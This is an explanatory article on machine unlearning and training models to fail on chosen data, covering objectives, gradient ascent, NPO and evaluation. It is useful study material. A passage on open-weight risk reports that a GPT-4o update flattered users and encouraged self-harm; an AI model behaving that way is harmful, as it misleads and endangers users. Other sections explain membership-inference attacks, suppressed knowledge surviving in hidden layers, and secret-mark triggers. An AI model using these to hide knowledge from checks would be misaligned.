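# Training a model to fail on chosen data while staying accurate elsewhere

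## The task and the ideas it rests on

Most machine learning aims to produce a model that predicts well on as much data as possible. A smaller body of work aims for a model that predicts well on one kind of data and, by design, badly on another. Developers train the model in the ordinary way on data they want it to handle, and also train it to move its predictions away from the right answers on data they want it to fail on.

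A language model might be meant to answer questions about biology but fail on questions about medicine. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained such models from scratch, the largest with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets). They ranked the documents in a large educational web corpus by medical content and removed the most medical ones, which made up a fifth of the text. After every fifty ordinary training updates, they made one update in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model got worse at predicting them.

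Medicine stands in here for more worrying subjects, such as weapons biology. Glarou and Jaggi took this set-up from Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show truly dangerous abilities, so they tried to keep medicine out of their models and biology in. This is a demanding test, because a paragraph on how a virus enters a cell could belong to either subject.

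### Basic terms

A distribution is a source of examples together with how likely each example is. One distribution might be all the medical text a model could meet, with common kinds weighted more heavily than rare ones. Trainers have only a finite sample from the distribution, and they hope that what the model picks up from it carries over to the rest. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "training" for reducing error on the finite dataset and "learning" for reducing expected error on the distribution behind it. The distinction also applies when the aim is to make a model fail. A developer who has made a model fail on a thousand medical documents has shown little until it also fails on medical documents not used in training.

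Each example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$, the right answer. For an image classifier the label is a category, such as "cat". For a language model it is the next token (a word or a piece of one), so ordinary text supplies its own labels. The model computes a score $z_k$ for every possible label $k$, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_\theta(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

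where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Cross-entropy loss is the penalty $\ell = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which depends only on the probability that the model gave to the right label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. Blind guessing among ten categories costs 2.30, and a probability of one in a thousand costs 6.91. There is no ceiling, so a model can score far worse than blind guessing simply by being confident and wrong.

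Training lowers the average loss through repeated gradient steps. Each step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the one in which the loss rises fastest, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives gradient ascent, which raises the loss. It is the simplest way to train for failure and the one Glarou and Jaggi mainly used. An epoch is one full pass through the training sample. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training and uses a broad corpus. Fine-tuning is any shorter training that starts from the pretrained parameters, usually on narrower data.

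### The goal in symbols

Write $P_r$ for the retained distribution, on which the model must stay accurate, and $P_p$ for the protected distribution, on which it should perform badly. Papers on language models tend to call samples from the two the retain set and the forget set, while papers on single-domain image classifiers speak of a source domain and a target domain. The expected losses are

$$R_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_r}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad R_p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_p}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

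and the task is to find a single $\theta$ for which $R_r$ is low and $R_p$ is high. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, fold the two into one quantity to minimise, $R_r(\theta) - \lambda R_p(\theta)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much retained accuracy the developer will give up for more failure.

High loss is only one way for a model to fail on the protected data. A developer may instead prefer uninformative output, meaning probabilities that stay the same whatever the input, such as equal probability for every label. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a general objective that allows either. It is a weighted sum of some suppression loss on the protected data, the usual loss on the retained data, and an optional penalty for moving far from the original parameters.

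An ordinary model's score on the same data is an obvious standard for the "low" half of the goal, but the "high" half has no such standard. Rathi and Radford want performance on the protected data to be as bad as possible, but other users of these methods would consider that a mistake.

The two halves of the task also conflict, because one set of parameters has to serve both. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, relative to a model trained on the whole corpus. For their largest model, it rose by 4.09 on medicine and by 0.59 on biology. The rise on biology is collateral damage caused by entanglement, which means that the two subjects depend on many of the same features. Most of that rise came before the wrong-way updates, since removing the medical documents had by itself raised the loss by 0.44 on biology and 1.27 on medicine. The updates then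 added 2.82 on medicine and only 0.15 on biology.

### Who wants a model that fails

The task was first motivated by concerns about personal data. European law lets people demand that a company erase their records, but a model trained on those records is still influenced by them after the files are deleted. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) cites an attack on a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Someone who had the model and a few demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with accuracy as high as 75%. Enforcement has been uneven. Xu and colleagues note that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but a court later overturned the decision.

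Deletion fits this group a little awkwardly because the person who requests it has no interest in making the model fail. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) argues that error on deleted records should be only as high as in a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without them. If the error is higher, an attacker who tests whether a given record was ever in the training data (a membership inference attack) can identify a deleted record by the model's unusually poor performance on it.

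The goal changes when the problem is bad data. If some training labels encode a bias, Kurmanji and colleagues want maximal error on those examples, since the model should never reproduce the labels. If the labels are plain mistakes, success means that the model stops confusing the categories. Bad data can also come from sabotage. Cao and Yang describe an attacker who signs up as a crowd worker and deliberately labels ordinary email as spam, and they report that mislabelling 3% of the training data was enough to weaken detection significantly. They also describe a colleague who lent out his laptop for one search about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and kept getting news about it on his phone, even after he had deleted the search.

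Much recent work on language models concerns hazardous knowledge, especially in models whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual protections fail for these models because whoever runs the model can switch off an external filter, and the developer cannot recall the copies. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights, and Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo even that. A developer can at most make the protection laborious to remove.

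Developers who keep their weights private have a milder form of the problem, since some customers may use knowledge about curing a disease to cause one. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) want to use a single training run to offer different customers different sets of abilities. Loss should be low on the abilities a customer is allowed to use and high on the rest.

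Licensing is the most commercial of the motives. Companies could already encrypt a model so that only a customer with the key could run it, but that customer could then use it on any data. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed restricting which data the model works on instead of who can run it, which they call applicability authorization. In their example, a company trains a recommender on adults' data and makes it work poorly for teenagers. The same method can establish who owns a model. The owner trains it to fail on images that carry a secret mark, and later shows that adding the mark sharply lowers its accuracy.

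### Two routes to one objective

Cao and Yang coined "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of chosen training data, with the goal that the system should then run "as if the data had never existed". This is quite different from making a model fail deliberately. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on the training data only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, the system subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

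Deep neural networks can't be reduced to a few sums, and it is hard to trace one example's effect on their weights. Researchers therefore turned to approximations, some of which push the model away from the examples it should forget. For example, Kurmanji and colleagues start with a copy of the trained model and train it to match the original's predictions on retained data and to diverge from them on the forget set. The range of things to forget also widened. Triantafillou and colleagues list toxic language, weapons knowledge, artistic styles and the Harry Potter books, none of which is a record that someone can look up and subtract.

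Much research tries to make models generalise across domains, so that a classifier trained on photographs also works on drawings. Wang and colleagues set out to do the reverse. Their basic loss is the loss on the source domain minus a scaled and capped loss on the protected domain. Like the work described above, they subtract a protected term from a retained term. Here, though, there was nothing to delete, because the model need never have been accurate on the protected domain.

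Deleting data and making a model fail on it are still different aims, and the results differ wherever a model generalises well. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a dataset of shapes from which someone deletes two circles and a star. A model retrained on the remaining data still gets the deleted circles right, because it can learn from plenty of other circles, but it gets the star wrong. This is a complete success as deletion, but it would not satisfy a licensor who wanted the model to fail on circles.

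Two proposals for terminology give "unlearning" nearly opposite meanings. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the deletion of particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing everything of that kind. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would limit "machine unlearning" to the deletion of particular examples and use words such as suppression, editing or alignment for the rest. Both groups measure success against a model that never trained on the data in question, and such a model may still do fairly well on that data.

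### Three questions about a model that has "forgotten"

In the simplest sense, a model has forgotten medicine if it performs badly on medical questions, which anyone can check by asking it some. Poor performance may be nearly all the owner needs if customers can reach the model only through a company's servers. But Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question in the protected set can score as well on such tests of forgetting as one that has lost the knowledge.

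A model can fail on the chosen data and still contain the information needed to answer correctly. For example, a two-class classifier that gets every protected image wrong has zero accuracy but has lost no information, since anyone can flip its answers and be right every time. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines information as removed if and only if the mutual information $I(U(\theta); Y)$ is zero, where $Y$ is the true answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. This means that the weights provide no information about the answer, so the classifier above does not meet the definition. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If that information has been removed, the weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949.

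Few methods seem to achieve that. *Suppression or Deletion (2026)* examined twelve of them on image classifiers and found that most left the features of the forgotten category intact in the middle layers, where an outside intervention could restore it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the definition only suits facts that nobody could guess. Much of medicine follows from biology, so a model that keeps its knowledge of biology will always hold some clues about medicine.

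That leaves the cost of recovery, the amount of further training that brings the ability back to a stated level. Glarou and Jaggi count it in tokens of biomedical articles. Their largest model needed 2.09 million to match one trained on the whole corpus, against 0.10 million where they had only filtered the data. The ratio is impressive, but either number is tiny beside the roughly 20 billion tokens of pretraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the quantity formally, as the first step at which the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a threshold $\epsilon$:

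$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) = \inf\{\, t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ stands for the attack, including the optimiser, the step sizes and the parameters the attacker may change, so the recovery cost depends on both the model and the attack. Tamper resistance is how high the recovery cost stays when the attacker chooses the attack to lower it.

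A model can recover quickly even when information is missing. Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose internal representation carries no information about the labels and which still recovers in a single gradient step. Slow recovery also does not prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger note that some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow, and after one of these, a long recovery could mean that the knowledge was missing or only hidden.

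## Choosing what failure on the protected data should look like

Before writing a loss function, a developer has to decide what the model should output on the protected data. An image classifier with ten categories can fail by always picking a wrong category, by guessing at random, or by performing like a half-trained version of itself. Someone who studies the outputs can learn different things from each kind of failure.

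### Possible targets

The most aggressive target is maximal error, where the model never gives the right label. Gradient ascent pushes the model towards this target, as do many of the licensing methods that Hong and colleagues survey, which maximise the divergence between predictions and true labels. Another method in their survey gives every protected image a specific wrong label by adding one to its category number, then trains the model on the new labels in the ordinary way.

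One possible target is chance-level output, where the predictions are unrelated to the input. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses this target for four-option tests and counts accuracy near 25% as success.

A third possibility is to match the error of a reference model retrained without the protected data, which can be low. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) removed a hundred images of one category from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A network retrained without those images misclassified only 19.3% of them. When they removed the whole category, the error was 100%, because the retrained network had no examples of that label. The error also depends on which examples are removed. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), the retrained model's error was 5.56% on a random forget set and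 zero on a worst-case one.

The retrained reference can also be ambiguous. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) points out that a large network can fit all its training data perfectly. The original model, which saw the deleted data, may then already have the lowest possible loss on the retained data, so low retained loss can't define forgetting. The paper proposes using the simplest model that fits the retained data as the reference, for example the one with the smallest parameters.

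Finally, the model can be trained to copy a weaker model's predictions. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) averages the predictions of several untrained networks and uses the result as the label, arguing that uniform or random labels are harder to learn. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses a partly trained teacher in place of the retrained reference, which takes more compute to produce. Stopping the teacher's training anywhere between 30% and 99% accuracy made little difference to the result.

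Occasionally a weak model is the goal. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) suppresses a model's programming knowledge so that it can play a beginner who then learns from a teacher. The model must be able to relearn, and it needs to retain some accuracy to play a beginner well.

### One score, three verdicts

Kurmanji and colleagues studied bias, mislabelled data and privacy separately, and their results show why one target doesn't suit all three. In one experiment they tried to make a network forget a hundred CIFAR-10 images from one category. Their SCRUB algorithm, which alternates suppression and retain steps, raised the error on those images to about 70%, against 30% for a network retrained without them. If the labels encoded a bias, SCRUB's result would be better, because the retrained network still gives the unwanted label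 70% of the time.

For mislabelled data, error on the forget set is a poor measure of whether unlearning worked. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels on 2,000 images from each of two categories, then tried a simpler method that subtracts the loss on the mislabelled images from the loss on the rest. Measured against the false labels, error on the mislabelled images rose from zero to 80%, closer to the retrained reference's 99%. But on new images from the two categories, measured against the true labels, error rose from 31% to 41%, compared with 15% for the retrained reference. The network had mostly stopped confusing the two categories with each other but had started assigning their images to other categories.

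### How errors expose deleted data

Membership inference is the danger in privacy cases. It works because networks tend to have lower loss on examples they trained on, so an attacker can train a simple classifier to separate training examples from other examples by their losses. After unlearning, the attacker tries to tell deleted examples from examples the model never saw. Accuracy of 50% means the attacker is only guessing.

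Kurmanji and colleagues ran this attack on networks that were meant to forget a hundred images. The attack was right 65% of the time on the original network and 54% on the retrained one. After SCRUB raised the error on the deleted images to 72%, the attack was right 78% of the time, so suppression had made the images easier to find than they were in the original network. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, where the error was lower, reduced the attack's accuracy to 59%.

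These numbers are meaningful only if the deleted and unseen images are comparable. If all the deleted images show cats, the unseen images must show cats too, or the attacker may just be recognising cats. Kurmanji and colleagues also adapted a stronger attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many "shadow" networks and records their confidence on an example, both when they have unlearned it and when they were never trained on it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group of confidence scores and checks which curve better explains the target network's score. A model can therefore match the retrained reference's average error and still reveal which examples were deleted, if its confidence on individual examples is unusual.

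Chance-level output can also reveal which data was deleted. When Golatkar and colleagues trained a network on random labels for the deleted images, the uncertainty of its predictions on them clustered near that of random guessing. A network retrained without those images predicted their labels with more confidence, because it had learned from similar images. They call this the Streisand effect, because trying to hide the images makes them more noticeable.

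Even where the retrained reference is always wrong, its mistakes have a pattern. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found that networks retrained without automobiles tend to call them trucks. They trained a simple classifier to recognise trucks from a network's truck score and then applied it to automobiles. On retrained networks it took 90% of the automobiles for trucks, but after gradient ascent the figure was 17%, and after SCRUB it was 10%. An attacker who knows what the pattern should be can spot the difference. Their remedy is to train towards

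$$q(k \mid x) \propto p(k \mid x)\, e^{\beta s_k} \quad \text{for } k \neq f, \qquad q(f \mid x) = 0$$

where $f$ is the forgotten category, $p$ is the original network's output, $s_k$ measures how similar category $k$ is to $f$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly similar categories benefit. This brought the figure to 84%.

Refusals cause the same problem in language models. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes how a refusal confined to one topic reveals what the developer removed, while a broader refusal damages retained behaviour. It proposes that an outsider should be unable to tell from the outputs whether a question lies inside the forgotten region. This matters to a person who wanted their name erased, but probably much less to a developer who withholds information about biological weapons and is happy to say so.

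### When zero accuracy is worse than guessing

Errors can also give away the right answers. Take ten equally common categories. Before seeing the model's prediction, an observer's uncertainty about the label is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The mutual information between the label $Y$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$ is the amount by which the prediction reduces that uncertainty:

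$$I(Y; \hat{Y}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{Y})$$

Suppose a model always answers "label plus one", with the tenth category wrapping round to the first. Its accuracy is zero, but anyone who knows the rule can subtract one and recover the label. Its predictions therefore carry all 3.32 bits of information about the label, as a perfect classifier's would. An ordinary classifier with 90% accuracy and evenly spread mistakes carries 2.54 bits.

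Now suppose the model picks one of the nine wrong categories at random. Its answer rules out one category and leaves nine equally likely, so the answer gives $\log_2 10 - \log_2 9 = \log_2(10/9) = 0.15$ bits of information about the correct category. Uniform guessing gives none, although its accuracy is 10%.

The figure of 0.15 bits applies to a single answer. If the model draws a new wrong category at random each time, someone who keeps asking about the same image will see all nine wrong categories after about 25 tries on average, and the remaining category is the right one. If the model shows its probabilities, one query is enough, because the right category is the one at zero. Gradient ascent on cross-entropy pushes the model towards this, because the loss grows without limit as the right category's probability approaches zero.

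*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes this concern in its definition of success for models that handle both images and text. When such a model has to choose among options, it should not consistently rank the right answer first or last, because consistently ranking it last encodes "reversible anti-knowledge". Accuracy alone can't confirm that a model meets this condition. The paper's method cut one model's multiple-choice accuracy on questions about people it was meant to forget from 49% to 1.7%, far below what guessing would normally give. The model could have scored that low by declining to choose or by steering away from the right option.

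Several checks help here:

- *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* trains a linear classifier to predict the right option from the model's output scores on half the questions, and tests it on the other half. It too should score 25%. A "label plus one" model would fail this check badly.
- *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) measures the entropy of the probabilities over the answer letters, meaning how evenly the model spreads them. Low entropy would show a model that is confidently wrong.
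- *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) puts the four options of ten questions in every possible order. Correct answers fell from 227 of 240 to 114 after unlearning. A changed preference for one answer position is unlikely to explain that, but 47.5% is still well above chance.

All three checks test only outputs, so they can miss features that survive in a network's middle layers. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one method reduced accuracy to at most 10% on each of ten forgotten categories, yet a linear probe's accuracy was still between 36% and 78%. Copying an untrained network has a related weakness. *RULER* (2026) reports that a model trained this way passed the output tests. But when 1% of the records were deleted, its internal representations of the deleted records were further from those of the retained records than after four other methods.

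A language model that chooses its next token at chance level produces gibberish. *BLADE* (2026) defends this because gibberish makes it obvious that the knowledge is missing, while a plausible false answer may mislead a user. Others prefer a readable refusal. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) takes the wording from the model's own replies to questions about things that don't exist. However, a model trained to refuse can also refuse questions it should still answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" and then collected 4,000 of its replies to such questions on neighbouring topics. Refusals and broken output made up 4.2% of the replies, ranging from 0.5% on space missions to 9.0% on topics close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Chen and colleagues add that models trained to refuse may still pick the right answer from a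 list.

### Deciding what counts as protected

A developer usually has only some samples from the protected distribution, and perhaps a classifier that finds more. The classifier's recall is the share of protected documents that it finds, and its precision is the share of the documents it selects that are protected. When recall is low, the model can keep learning from the protected documents the classifier misses, and when precision is low, the developer applies suppression steps to data the model should handle well.

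Precision falls most when the protected subject is rare. Suppose 10,000 documents in a million are protected, and a classifier finds 95% of them but wrongly selects 2% of the rest. It selects 9,500 protected documents and 19,800 others, so its precision is only 32%. About two thirds of the suppression steps would then train the model to fail on the wrong data.

Requests from rights holders are harder still, because they name a song or a book and leave the developer to find the text. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) found phrases from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus. Its lyrics also appeared in a Python file and a sandwich review. When the researchers used a standard text search to build forget sets for fifty works at a time, unlearning reduced the number of passages that six models could reproduce by an average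 of 21% for the requested works and 23% for works nobody had asked to suppress. Using the test passages themselves as the forget set suppressed the requested works almost completely, but it still harmed other works and, in some models, general ability.

Average accuracy can also hide subtopics that the model still knows. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) divides cybersecurity into separate skills and finds that some, such as reconnaissance, remain largely unaffected when overall accuracy suggests success. A developer who wants to remove a whole subject therefore needs a score for each part of it.

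How far failure should extend beyond the sample depends on the purpose. Someone who deletes a photograph of a cat does not want the model to fail on other cats. With hazardous knowledge, failure should extend further, because a user can ask for the same fact in many ways. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* therefore requires suppression under both seen and unseen wordings. This is hard to achieve with refusals. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" often don't give that reply when someone rewords the question.

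For copyright, the model should fail on some requests about a protected work and still answer others. Jha and colleagues want a model to stop reproducing passages but still be able to say where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. Licensors may not be able to describe the protected data at all. Hong and colleagues distinguish methods for cases where the protected domain is known in advance from methods that must make the model fail on everything except the source domain. The second kind must generate examples of other domains from source images.

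The table pairs each purpose with a target and a measurement. In every case the developer also has to check accuracy on retained data.

| Purpose | Target on the protected data | Measurement that would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Removing biased labels | Maximal error against those labels | The model almost never predicts the unwanted labels |
| Correcting mislabelled data | The true labels | Error on new images from the confused categories is as low as in the retrained reference |
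| Deleting personal records | Error of the retrained reference | Membership inference is right about 50% of the time, with unseen examples of the same kind for comparison |
| Deleting a whole category without trace | The retrained reference's pattern of mistakes | Forgotten images resemble the nearest category as often as they do in the retrained reference |
| Withholding hazardous knowledge | Chance-level output, or a refusal in open conversation | Forced-choice accuracy and a probe on the output scores are both at chance, for every subtopic and for new wordings |
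| Stopping reproduction of a song or book | Low probability for the exact text | Passages are no longer extractable, and factual questions about the work still get correct answers |
| Licensing a model for one domain | Chance-level output on other domains | Accuracy and a probe on the output scores are both at chance on unseen images from those domains |
| Simulating a beginner | Output of a weaker model | Accuracy matches a beginner's and improves with teaching |

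## Building a loss that pushes predictions away from the labels

Once a developer has chosen a target, training needs a loss that falls as the model approaches it. The simplest is the weighted objective given earlier, here called $J$:

$$J(\theta) = R_r(\theta) - \lambda R_p(\theta)$$

One gradient step on $J$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla R_r + \eta\lambda \nabla R_p$. This is an ordinary step on retained data plus gradient ascent on protected data at $\lambda$ times the learning rate. In symbols, the more general objective of Xu and colleagues is

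$$J(\theta) = \lambda_r L_r(\theta) + \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \gamma\, \Omega(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $L_r$ is the retain loss, $L_f$ is the suppression loss and $\Omega$ penalises distance from the original parameters $\theta_0$. Gradient ascent is the choice $L_f = -R_p$, and the other losses below replace it with something else.

The retain loss can be ordinary cross-entropy or a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier predictions. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k / q_k)$, which is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares several retain terms with the same suppression loss and recommends KL divergence, which protected retained data more strongly than cross-entropy did.

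A heavier retain term can even improve forgetting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. As they raised the retain weight from 0 to 2, the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors became more like that of the retrained reference model, but raising the weight from 2 to 5 made the two less alike. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the suppression term removes the facts.

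### Why gradient ascent does not stop

Cross-entropy depends on the scores $z_k$, usually called logits, as $\ell = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. Ordinary training moves against this gradient, so it raises the true label's logit by $\eta(1 - p_y)$. As the model becomes confident and right, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the push fades.

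Ascent reverses the signs. It lowers the true logit by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and raises each wrong one by $\eta p_k$. The push is weakest when the model is confident and right, and approaches full strength as $p_y$ approaches zero. *CE-U* (2025) points out that this is backwards, because the examples the model has already forgotten get the strongest push. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that ascent has little effect on well-memorised data, whose gradient is close to zero when unlearning begins.

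Take three labels with logits $(2, 1, 0)$, the first being correct, and suppose that training can adjust the logits directly with a learning rate of 1. The probabilities are $(0.665, 0.245, 0.090)$ and the loss is 0.41. One ascent step gives

$$(2, 1, 0) + (-0.335,\ 0.245,\ 0.090) = (1.665,\ 1.245,\ 0.090)$$

The probabilities become $(0.537, 0.352, 0.111)$ and the loss rises to 0.62. The next push on the true logit is 0.463, larger than the first. After five steps, the true label has a probability of 0.007, the push is 0.993, and the second label has a probability of 95%. Ascent raises each wrong label's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable wrong label ends up with almost all of the probability.

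Cross-entropy is unbounded above, so $-\lambda R_p$ is unbounded below for any positive $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, raising the protected loss by 100 lowers $J$ by 10, so $J$ would still fall if the retained loss rose by 9, which is enough to ruin the model. The weights can also diverge. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) analyses pure gradient ascent in a feedforward network and proves that the weights and their gradients can grow without bound. The gradient with respect to each logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but the gradient for a weight also depends on the network's other weights and activations, and those keep growing.

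Zhang and colleagues found that on TOFU, ascent alone quickly reduced the model's general usefulness to zero and turned its answers to gibberish. The model's resemblance to the retrained reference improved briefly and then fell too. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the best point came at the sixth gradient step. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern in when to stop. Using a local approximation, Di and colleagues show that even well-behaved ascent leads to the retrained reference only if the gradients satisfy a special condition. Otherwise, the model can end up further from the reference than it started.

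### Slowing ascent down

One remedy is to stop once the right answer is no more likely than a uniform guess. With $K$ labels, the truncated loss that Glarou and Jaggi tested is

$$L_f = \max\{\log p_\theta(y \mid x),\ -\log K\}$$

The gradient is zero whenever $p_y$ is below $1/K$. In the three-label example, ascent would stop after the third step, with the true label at 0.15 and the second label at 0.73. The loss therefore has a floor, but the output can still be confidently wrong. The threshold is also very low for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it corresponds to a loss of 10.8, far worse than a model would get by predicting from token frequencies alone.

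The inverted hinge loss, from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), compares the true label with its strongest rival:

$$L_f = 1 + p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k$$

The loss stays between 0 and 2, and its gradient with respect to the true label's logit shrinks as $p_y$ approaches zero. But it reaches its minimum only when the model assigns all the probability to one wrong label.

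Wang and colleagues keep ascent but weight each token's term by $p^\alpha$. This offsets the large multiplier that ascent gives to tokens the model has mostly forgotten, which arises because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. If each step treats the weight as a constant, the push on the true logit becomes $p^\alpha(1-p)$. With $\alpha = 5$, one of their settings, the push is 0.059 at a probability of 0.9, 0.016 at 0.5 and 0.000009 at 0.1. In practice this works like early stopping for each token separately. The developer has to choose $\alpha$, and a high value can leave a token fairly likely.

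Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows ascent by comparing the model with its original version. It comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred answer and treat the protected text as the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

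Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, $\pi_0$ is the same probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by an adaptive weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_0^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models agree, so $W = 1$ and NPO behaves like ascent. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to 0.18 when the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value. Smaller values of $\beta$ make the weight fall more slowly, and NPO approaches ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. NPO has no exact stopping point, because the loss reaches zero only in the limit. But Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of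 steps under NPO, and linearly with the number of steps under ascent.

Each answer gets a single weight, so suppression of a long answer can stop too early. If each of 100 tokens becomes just 5% less likely, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.6% of its original value. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ is 0.01 and suppression has almost stopped, though the model can still recite the text. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is still 0.75. SimNPO, a later variant, divides the log-probability by the answer's length and drops the comparison with the original model. Wang and colleagues instead compute a separate weight for each token.

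NPO also doesn't specify what the model should produce instead of the protected answer, as *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The retain term has to specify this. With a retain term, Zhang and colleagues got fluent answers that followed the usual templates but had the wrong facts.

### Training towards another answer

Hong and colleagues report that losses based on maximising error can have trouble converging, and that methods with a specific substitute target converge better. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) similarly divides language-model losses into divergence-based and convergence-based ones.

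The uniform distribution $U$ is the most neutral target, and it needs no labels. The usual loss is

$$D(p_\theta \,\|\, U) = \log K - H(p_\theta)$$

where $H$ is entropy, so minimising the loss maximises the model's uncertainty. It stops at zero, when every label has probability $1/K$. This loss starts slowly on confident predictions. With three labels and a true-label probability of 0.999, its push on the true logit is only 0.008. Swapping the two arguments to get $D(U \,\|\, p_\theta)$ gives a push of $p_k - 1/K$, which is 0.666 in the same case. In a language model this target destroys grammar along with the facts, because "the" has to be as likely as any other token.

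Wrong-label training keeps ordinary cross-entropy but replaces the label $y$ with some $\tilde{y} \neq y$, giving $L_f = -\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$. This loss has a minimum of zero, reached when the model gives the substitute label probability 1. If the substitute follows a fixed rule such as "label plus one", the correct answer remains fully recoverable, as the earlier calculation showed. Drawing a new label at random from all $K$ classes at every step avoids this, because the average gradient on logit $k$ is again $p_k - 1/K$, which moves the model towards uniform output. If each example instead keeps one randomly drawn label throughout training, a large network can memorise the new labels.

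For language models, the substitute answer is often a sentence such as "I don't know". Wang and colleagues found that training on this reply may teach it to the model without removing the original answer. On one TOFU task, a score for how easily the original answers could be extracted from the model rose from 0.77 to 0.84. Preference training that ranks "I don't know" above the original answer has a bounded loss, but *Distribution Preference Optimization* warns that it can also cause unnecessary refusals.

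Inverse cross-entropy replaces the label vector $y$ with $1 - y$, which puts a 1 on every wrong label:

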